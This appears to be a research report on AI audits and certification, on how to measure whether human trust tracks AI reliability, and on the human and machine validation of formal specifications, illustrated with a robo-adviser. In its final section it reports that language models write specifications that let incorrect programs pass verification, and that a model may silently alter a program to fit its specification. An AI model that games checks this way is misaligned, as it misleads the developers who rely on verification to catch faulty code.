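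These developers must write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act, which also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting processes to showing that those processes work as intended. The audits mainly certify a process, so how much assurance they give depends heavily on how demanding a framework each developer writes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers could comply with equally strict federal rules instead of the state's, if Illinois designates any. LegiScan's summary lists no requirement for a formal specification, and an audit about catastrophic risk would be of little use to a client worried about her portfolio.

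California has a law regulating AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law's rules, and anyone can report misconduct to the state. The law does not require a formal specification of any AI system. Ramos, a local news reporter, describes a companion law, SB 813, that creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

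### Objections to relying on certifiers

Critics of certification often object first that certifiers usually depend financially on the firms they judge. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, and an EU firm can generally choose any notified body. If an annual audit pays $200,000 and clients usually stay for five years, an auditor who loses a client by failing it in the first year gives up $800,000. She also risks her reputation if she passes a bad system, but if disgrace would cost her $5 million, leniency still pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 16%. The chance could easily be that low for a robo-adviser, whose faults may take years to appear.

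California's rules partly address auditors' conflicts of interest. A registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or audit a firm in which she has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. If she breaks the rules, the state can remove her from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The rules are sensible, but they don't remove an auditor's wish to be hired again. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee itself. The EU comes closest to this with biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

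Some criteria are also so vague that it is hard to see how a system could fail them. The Austrian research centre Know Center awards a "Trustworthy AI" seal whose criteria include "Economic viability", "Sustainability" and "Digital Humanism". Its leaflet leaves the details to a separate assessment guideline, which may be stricter than the headings suggest. But a customer who sees only the headings can't say what a robo-adviser would have to do to violate digital humanism, and so learns little from being told that it didn't. The rule that no cautious client gets a risky share above 0.6 is far narrower, but everybody can agree on what would break it.

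Defenders reply that standards give vague legal words a precise meaning over time, as they have for other products. The EU's postponement suggests that this will be slow for AI. Defenders can also say that some vagueness is useful, because it lets an expert refuse a product for a reason nobody foresaw. For example, a robo-adviser's questionnaire might confuse older clients into overstating how much risk they want to take. The robo-adviser may still satisfy every formal rule about its outputs, but an assessor with a general duty to consider fairness can refuse it. This is a good reply for an assessor who does sometimes refuse products, and a certifier could make it more convincing by publishing how many applicants it has turned down and why.

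The objection about updates is harder to answer. Know Center's seal is valid for 24 months, during which the firm commits to regular self-assessments and Know Center can revoke the seal. A firm may replace its model several times in that period. Under the AI Act, the firm must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Systems that keep learning after release don't need one for changes the firm specified in advance. But the firm has to recognise which changes matter, and with a neural network it may not know until it has tested the new version. Many products also run on another company's model. The amended Act requires high-risk providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, which should help if the supplier notices the problem.

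A certificate could instead identify the exact model file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The client's app could then hide the seal whenever the code no longer matched, which would protect her against the engineer who swaps in a faulty model behind the same screens. But every improvement to the model would also invalidate the certificate. That is tolerable if the certifier can rerun a proof checker or tests automatically. Inspecting a firm's procedures takes much longer, but procedures change less often than models, so a process certificate can reasonably remain valid through several updates. A client who relies on one has to accept that perhaps nobody outside the firm has examined the version investing her money.

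## How to measure whether trust follows reliability

A client's trust in a robo-adviser is warranted only if it would fall once the adviser got worse, and she may not know whether it would. Researchers can test this by changing a system and recording how people respond, but the result depends on what they record.

Researchers use three kinds of measure. In questionnaires, people report how much they trust a system. Behavioural measures count how often people follow its advice, and decision quality is the share of people's final answers that are right.

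### What each measure misses

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a typical questionnaire item, asking people to move a slider to show how strongly they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". An item like this can reveal an attitude that behaviour hides, such as the doubts of a client who accepts every recommendation. But a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean that someone expects the system to be right 70% of the time, so we can't tell whether 70 is too high. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same point about studies that report only an overall level of trust, since calibration is a relation between trust and performance.

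Subtracting a score for the user's trust from a score for the AI's trustworthiness doesn't reliably show whether the two match. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that compared these scores and classed all users as trusting too little before they had exchanged any messages with the AI, because the scores came from different kinds of evidence and started at different points. A trust questionnaire can also be a poor measure of trust, as researchers found in an experiment with drones.

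Some studies ask people about their behaviour instead of observing it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports "intended reliance", a questionnaire measure of people's willingness to use a system for later tasks. People may not use the system as they say they will.

Counting how often people follow advice avoids that problem but has another. Suppose an AI system gives advice on 100 cases with two possible answers each, and is right on 80 of them. Two users see the same advice:

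| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 64 | 76 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Final answers that are right | 68 | 92 |

With two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is right, so A gets 64 + 4 = 68 of the 100 cases right and B gets 76 + 16 = 92. A follows the AI 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and she would have got 80 cases right by following it every time. Her agreement rate still matches the AI's reliability exactly, as does B's, so agreement rates alone might make both look perfectly calibrated.

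Decision quality distinguishes the two users, and it is the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, 16 of which reported accuracy. But accuracy also depends on how good the AI is and how much the person already knows. When an AI is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. If A followed the AI in 90% of the cases where it was right and 90% of those where it was wrong, she would get 74 right instead of 68.

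*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People followed the AI more when it gave explanations, but there was no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

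### Answering before and after the advice

B might have got all 92 of her right answers without the AI. To find out whether an AI helped someone, researchers use the judge-adviser design from psychology. The person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what they would have done without help.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on it, since she may simply be keeping her own view. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and Raees and Papangelis found that nearly half of the experiments they reviewed used them. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how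 often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

The next table adds first answers to the example, along with a user C who never changes her mind. It assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI has confirmed.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Final answers right | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
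| Relative AI reliance | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

B and C match in how often they follow right advice, how often they follow wrong advice, and how many final answers they get right, but the AI corrected 16 of B's mistakes and none of C's. The share of good corrections A accepts and the share of bad ones she resists add up to 100%, which is what a person would get by tossing a weighted coin whenever she and the AI disagreed. For example, someone who switches 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, accepts 60% of the good corrections and resists 40% of the bad ones. A total above 100% shows that a person can tell good corrections from bad ones to some extent, and B's total is 180%.

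The design may change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because making people commit to an answer before they see advice is one of the methods designers use to reduce overreliance. In ordinary use, a robo-adviser's client sees a recommended portfolio without first drawing up her own. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a design with two or more steps. Of the 22, 20 used novices or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI, so the results may not carry over to a doctor using a real system in her own specialty.

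### What better use of the advice would be worth

Relative self-reliance always counts giving up a right answer for wrong advice as a failure. That is harsh if nobody could have known the advice was wrong. A patient who is right half the time and follows a program that is right 80% of the time has made a sensible choice, even when the program is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads researchers into contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the mistakes often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

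Their solution is to compare people with an ideally rational person who sees the same information. They define reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

*γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer)*

They then calculate three scores. The baseline, *R₀*, is the better of always following the AI and always following oneself. The benchmark, *R*, is what a rational person would score by choosing between the two answers case by case. The third score, *Rₘ*, is what she would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but could choose the cases. If the real person scores *S*, her losses are

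*reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rₘ − S) / (R − R₀)*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by *R − R₀* expresses it as a share of what the person could have gained by combining her judgement with the AI's.

User A disagreed with the AI on 50 cases, and the AI was right on 40 of them. If the details of a case always reveal who is right, a rational person would follow the AI on those 40 and score 90. A followed it on only 30. She would have scored 80 if the AI had been right on all 30, but she scored 68. So she lost 10 points by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. User B scored 92 out of a possible 96 and lost all 4 points by following the AI too rarely.

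The diagnosis changes if nothing in a case indicates whether the AI is wrong. A's best policy is then to follow the AI every time, which would score 80. Nobody could choose better than she did which cases to follow it on, so her entire 12-point shortfall comes from following the AI too rarely. To help her, a designer would need to know which situation she was in, because teaching her to spot mistakes is useless if nobody can spot them.

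Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. They calculate the upper limit by assuming that the details of each case settle who is right, and the lower limit by grouping similar cases and working out what a rational person could learn from each group. They report that their conclusions from three earlier experiments held under both limits.

In one of these experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on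 fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing from using her own judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

The method needs an agreed score for every outcome, which is easy for exam questions and hard for a decision about savings.

### Changing the reliability

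All of these measures describe how people use one system. To find out whether people's trust is warranted, researchers have to change the system's reliability and measure again.

Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% reliable, she switches to its answer in 85% of their disagreements. When researchers replace it with a model that is 60% reliable, she still switches in 80%. Her switching rate fell by 5 points, while the AI's reliability fell by 30. She gets 87% of her answers right with the first model but only 62% with the second, which is worse than the 70% she gets alone.

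Her reliance should not necessarily have moved by 30 points. If she can't spot individual mistakes, she does best to follow the AI every time when it is more accurate than she is, and never when it is less accurate. If her own accuracy is between 65% and 75%, a fall in the AI's reliability from 90% to 75% should leave her reliance unchanged, but a fall from 75% to 65% should take it from 100% to zero. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate people are without help before they can say that reliance moved too little.

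Studies also have to measure reliance from cases where the person and the AI disagree, rather than from overall agreement. If the same person never looked at the advice, her answers would still match the AI's 66% of the time when it was 90% reliable and 54% of the time when it was 60% reliable, because two accurate sources agree more often. Her reliance would appear to change by 12 percentage points, making her look more responsive than someone who reads every recommendation.

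In a test of this kind, Holland and colleagues asked participants to judge whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and answered again, 300 times in all. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

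Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 points per step in the first group and fell by about 3 points per step in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Reliance followed reliability, though weakly, and the trust ratings alone would not have shown this. The researchers analysed only 80 of the 139 people they recruited, excluding anyone whose first answers were close to guesswork. They suspect that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance.

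Researchers can test whether trust follows reliability by making a system less accurate and seeing whether people rely on it less. If people learn the right answers as they go, the test shows whether they notice that the system has got worse. If researchers only display a new accuracy figure, it shows whether people respond to that figure. Everything else should stay the same, since people might abandon a worse model only because it is slower. Researchers can also run the opposite test by improving the look of the screens without changing the model, in which case any increase in reliance is unwarranted.

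### When people use what they do not trust

Holland and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour without changing their stated trust. In contrast, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of earlier research, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use of the automation. The average correlation between trust and use across people was also quite low, so people who reported more trust did not necessarily use automation more. Similarly, in a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

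Newer studies find that stated trust is linked to reliance, but the strength of the link varies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's answers on a trust scale and how often they followed the AI was 0.43, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Among dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust accounted for 5.8%. Those who trusted the system more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at keeping to their own correct answers. This suggests that trust made them more willing to follow the system without making them better at judging when to follow it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that trust in a chatbot's competence weakly predicted reliance, while the other kinds of trust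 measured in the study did not predict it.

Some of this weakness probably comes from the questionnaires, since two people with the same attitude may choose different points on a slider. But trust and use can also differ for good reasons. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make automation err more often, which lowers trust, while also making people feel less able to do the task without the automation.

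In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching staff more than AI, which they knew made things up and was weak at mathematics. Yet they said they used AI more, because it was always available and they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of staff.

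Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but their evidence is weak because it comes from eight interviews in which students described their own habits. They also use "reliance" to mean turning to AI for help, not accepting what it says. A student who distrusts a chatbot can sensibly ask it a question at 2 AM and then check the answer against a textbook. Still, the study identifies an influence that most experiments exclude by design, which is the alternative to using AI. Laboratory participants choose only whether to follow the AI, while in ordinary life the alternative may be an embarrassing conversation or no help at all. Making these students' trust more accurate might therefore not change how often they use AI.

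### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Most of this research assumes that trust should match reliability. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes calibrated trust as the "productive middle ground" between accepting everything and rejecting everything. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) says calibration is necessary for making the best decision, and reports that an algorithm for deciding when to use an AI's advice would have improved results in data from earlier experiments.

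Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply the goal of matching trust to reliability far too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its reliability, but that is little evidence of whether she decided well. She could have waited, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

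Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, from "large-world" problems, where they can't. Calibration requires somebody to know which advice was correct, but a large-world problem may have no correct answer. Calibration also assumes that a person's goals don't change, although talking to an AI may change them. And it treats a decision as a choice to accept or reject a recommendation, when the hard part may be working out what to decide. Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal definition, such as Guo and colleagues', wouldn't solve these problems because it works only once the goals and options are settled.

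The point about changing goals seems right and applies to the robo-adviser. Suppose a cautious client becomes bolder after a month of cheerful messages from the app. A risky portfolio that used to be unsuitable now fits her stated wishes, so her reliance on the adviser looks more appropriate even though the advice is no better. None of the rates above would show that this improvement came from a change in her wishes.

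The hiker is a less convincing example. She trusted the tool to find the shorter path, and it did. If she also assumed that the path was safe, she trusted the tool for something outside its stated purpose, which is a familiar kind of misplaced trust. If she made no such assumption, she forgot to consider the storm, and no measure of trust would show this. But trust would be no less important if an AI helped her consider such things. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options as well as choose among them. A hiker who asks an AI to list her options still has to judge whether the list is complete, and a missing option may be harder to notice than a wrong answer.

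Benk and Sokol accept calibrating trust as a goal for well-defined problems, but their argument limits the use of measures that need an answer key, including Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. The causal test for warranted trust doesn't need an answer key. For example, nobody can say which career a graduate should choose, but researchers could give some graduates AI advice based on their debts and qualifications, and give others equally fluent AI advice that takes neither into account. If the second group relies on the advice just as much, their trust doesn't depend on its quality.

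## Whether a specification says what users need

A robo-adviser that has been correctly proved to follow a rule can still harm its clients if the rule permits something they would never have accepted. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Somebody therefore has to read the rule and judge it, and many formal methods researchers think people can. A specification may be a few lines long, with a definite meaning for every symbol, whereas a neural network consists of millions of numbers without obvious meaning.

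### Two formulas

Specifications for systems that act over time often use temporal logic, the language in which Yu and colleagues wrote requirements for their automated car. In its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), time is an endless sequence of moments, and a formula picks out the sequences that are acceptable. Here are two examples:

*□ ¬PickUp(crate 8)*

*□ (Request → ◇ Paid)*

The square means "always", the diamond "eventually" and *¬* "not". The first formula, adapted from *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), requires that a robot never pick up crate 8. The second requires that whenever a client asks for her money, the firm eventually pays her. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) gives these two kinds of rule their usual names, safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something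 good eventually does.

The second formula is easy to read and approve, but a firm can satisfy it by paying after 40 years or by answering three requests with one payment. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and numerical measurements, so an engineer can limit the delay by writing *◇[0,5] Paid*, which requires payment within five days. A payment of one penny would still satisfy this formula if the engineer defined *Paid* as any payment at all.

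### Whether people can tell what a specification permits

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can understand temporal logic specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described these specifications as interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

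The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of STL constraints on blue's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win. If not, they had to say whether blue could lose or no plan could meet the constraints. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for right answers.

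Participants judged correctly whether a specification was valid 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Siu and colleagues showed participants the constraints in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. More complex specifications weren't significantly harder, though all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

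People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A firm may therefore learn little by asking an expert whether she is sure about a specification.

The most worrying result was that participants usually judged specifications valid, even those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But one winning plan shows only that the specification allows success, and a valid specification has to rule out every failure. If a reader approves invalid specifications along with valid ones, her trust doesn't depend on what they permit, so it fails the causal test for warranted trust.

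In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which participants judged whether a specification was valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw routes for the blue player before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification to call it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

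| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing routes took almost twice as long and made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.45). However, the groups had only 13 to 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten points.

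The routes people drew help explain the result. In the group without feedback, a third of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to obey. People who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. Some people therefore understood the constraints well enough to follow them but still missed the danger, while others probably rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

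### Where readers and writers go wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL). They started after two of them attended a research talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

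| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Some of the writing errors came from reasonable readings of ambiguous English. The most common error, though, was leaving out an "always" (□). Without it, the rule about withdrawals becomes *Request → ◇ Paid*, which applies only to the first moment. If a client asks for her money on the second day and never gets it, the firm has still met the rule, and a verifier would confirm this.

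Students also misread "until". In LTL, *HoldCash U Confirm* means that the adviser holds cash until the client confirms, and that the client eventually does confirm. Half of the 2021 students missed the second part at least once when reading formulas. An engineer who missed it here would have written a rule that the adviser breaks whenever a client changes her mind and never confirms.

People can misread requirements even when they are written in restricted English. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested HanforPL, a language in which engineers write requirements by filling in standard sentences, each with a fixed formal meaning. They showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, a sentence and a timing diagram and asked whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence. Guessing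 would be right 50% of the time. People without training in the language were right 75% of the time and those with some training 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Almost everyone understood "it is always the case that R holds". But 36% misjudged a case under the sentence "if R holds, then S holds as well", because they thought it forbade S without R. A reader who made the same mistake about the robo-adviser's rule that cautious clients get low-risk portfolios would think it barred bolder clients from them. Far fewer people understood "once R becomes satisfied". When R was already true at the start of the diagram, only 11% to 17% answered correctly, because most people counted R as becoming true and the formal meaning did not. The language's designers had also mistakenly used "holds after at most" some number of seconds to mean "holds from then on" in one pattern and "holds for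 a while" in another.

Henkel and colleagues still consider the language understandable, because they chose many questions to test awkward phrases and people did well on the patterns that industry uses most. Their conclusion is fair for everyday use. But the main advantage of proof over testing is that it covers unusual cases, and those were where people misread the rule.

### From games to real systems

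Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to people who validate real robots. Most of their participants were new to the task, and a mistake cost them 67 cents. Someone who approves the rules for a real car has probably worked with such cars for years, can ask colleagues, and may lose her job if she is wrong. But she also has to judge far longer specifications, in a world where other agents move.

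The task also differs from real validation in a more basic way. Participants were checking by hand whether every permitted plan would win, which a solver could have done in moments because "Blue wins" has an exact definition. In real validation, nobody has a formula for what the client wants, and the hard part is noticing that an outcome is unacceptable. People may well be better at this than at reasoning about every permitted plan. For example, a client who can't work out what a rule permits may recognise a terrible portfolio at once.

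For this reason, the figure of 45% is weak evidence of how often an engineer would approve a bad rule for a car. The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over. Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed Greenman's data, and they cite earlier evidence of it among computer scientists reading another formal language. Both experiments also count against the claim that a formula is easy to check merely because it is short and precise.

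### What a correct proof leaves out

Even if experts read a specification correctly, the finished system can fail in ways that the proof doesn't cover. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to agree on their data even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. They found 16 bugs:

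| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools accept any program if the prover crashes |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |

They searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the procedures that keep the computers in agreement, and found none. Even mature distributed systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs seem to have worked very well for the part they covered.

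One of the specification bugs was a missing requirement. Networks sometimes duplicate a message, and a program that gets no reply may send its request again, so a server needs to recognise repeats. Otherwise, a bank's server could make the same transfer twice. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the verifier still accepted the program.

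IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that in their view linearizability, the property they had proved, did not include this protection. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still call the omission a bug because applications generally expect the protection. Specialists can disagree about what a property's name implies, so a customer who sees only the name can't know which protections she is getting.

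Chapar is an example of a system with a wrong world model. Its proof was correct for a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently prevent people using one server from seeing an update, and could block later updates as well.

Most of the bugs were in unverified components. For example, a client of Verdi could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, because the code that packed up requests didn't guard against it. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which is a serious failure in systems meant to keep working when one computer breaks. The robo-adviser's equivalent is the code that sends a portfolio to the broker. If that code swaps two clients' orders, both clients get the wrong investments, whatever was proved about their portfolios.

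The tool bugs could lead a firm to think it had a proof when it didn't. One of IronFleet's programs stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The fault was in an auxiliary script rather than in the part that reasons about proofs, so a firm that uses a small, well-tested proof checker also has to make sure that nothing misreports the checker's result.

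Three prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail. But the bugs clustered in the specifications, auxiliary tools and connecting code, which typically amount to a few hundred lines, and this suggests where to look for bugs in other verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might detect a smaller share of new ones, but the result shows that ordinary testing can cover much of what a proof leaves out.

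### Specifications written by language models

Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have started asking language models to write them. Engineers will notice if a model's specification is too strong, because correct programs will fail verification. But if the specification is too weak, the verifier will report success even for incorrect programs.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to find the first place where 20 occurs in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A model might write a specification requiring only that the program return a place containing 20. A program that returns the fourth place could be proved to satisfy that specification, even though the right answer is the second.

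Researchers gave six models 581 tasks from programming contests and asked them to write a specification for each. They checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it handled every case correctly.

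| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

The three open models passed between 22% and 26% of the tasks, partly because they often made syntax errors. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't, so a developer who tested them only on correct examples would have missed the problem. Newer models may well do better.

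A model can write a wrong specification for a problem it can solve. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it to write an ordinary program for each. It succeeded on 153. It also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones (26%).

The danger is greater when the model can see a faulty program while it writes the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written programs, 903 of them incorrect. They gave the models each program with a plain-English statement of what it should do, without telling them whether the program was correct. A good specification would make the verifier reject an incorrect program, but the models sometimes wrote specifications that incorrect programs passed. Either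 the specification was too weak to expose the mistake, or the model had copied the mistake into it.

More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also found that these formal specifications were worse at predicting whether a program met its requirements than a model's reasoning about the program in ordinary language. A successful verification, which developers usually treat as good news, could here mean that the model had written down what the program did rather than what it should do. *Spec-Harness* (2026) says that a model may also silently alter the program to fit its specification, and that existing methods do not check for this.

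Tests of earlier models show more clearly how such specifications fail. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, had to insert checks into correct programs. It scored 0.89 for writing checks that ran and 0.63 for checks that held on the correct program, but only 0.26 for checks that caught faulty versions. A check that a list's length is at least zero, for example, is useless because it is true of every list. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL. It translated one "unless" as "not", when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

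Contest problems are unusually favourable for testing specifications, because each has a complete written statement and thousands of people have tried to break the solutions. A robo-adviser's client may never have written down what she wants, so there are no correct answers to test a model's version against. She, or someone acting for her, has to look at what the specification permits.

### Helping people to check a specification

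The simplest way to help users check a formula is to translate it into plain language. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain each formula by matching its parts to parts of the original requirement, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. A program can also translate by fixed rules. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) builds test data with rules that turn *□φ* into "always φ holds", where *φ* is any formula. The same rules could also show users what they are approving.

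A fixed rule for translating formulas into English can't invent anything, but it passes on the ambiguity of words such as "until". A language model can explain more freely, but if it misread "unless" when writing the formula, it may repeat the mistake in its explanation. The experiments give little support for translation alone. English text didn't help Siu and colleagues' participants, and Henkel and colleagues' readers misunderstood English sentences. Better wording may help a little. Greenman and colleagues saw signs of improvement when they renamed a confusing operator from "after" to "next_state". Henkel and colleagues propose adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently" to their sentences, but have not yet tested the new versions.

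Examples are more promising because they show what a specification allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates behaviour satisfying a formula so that users can compare it with what they meant. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. This finding comes from their own experience rather than a test with other users.

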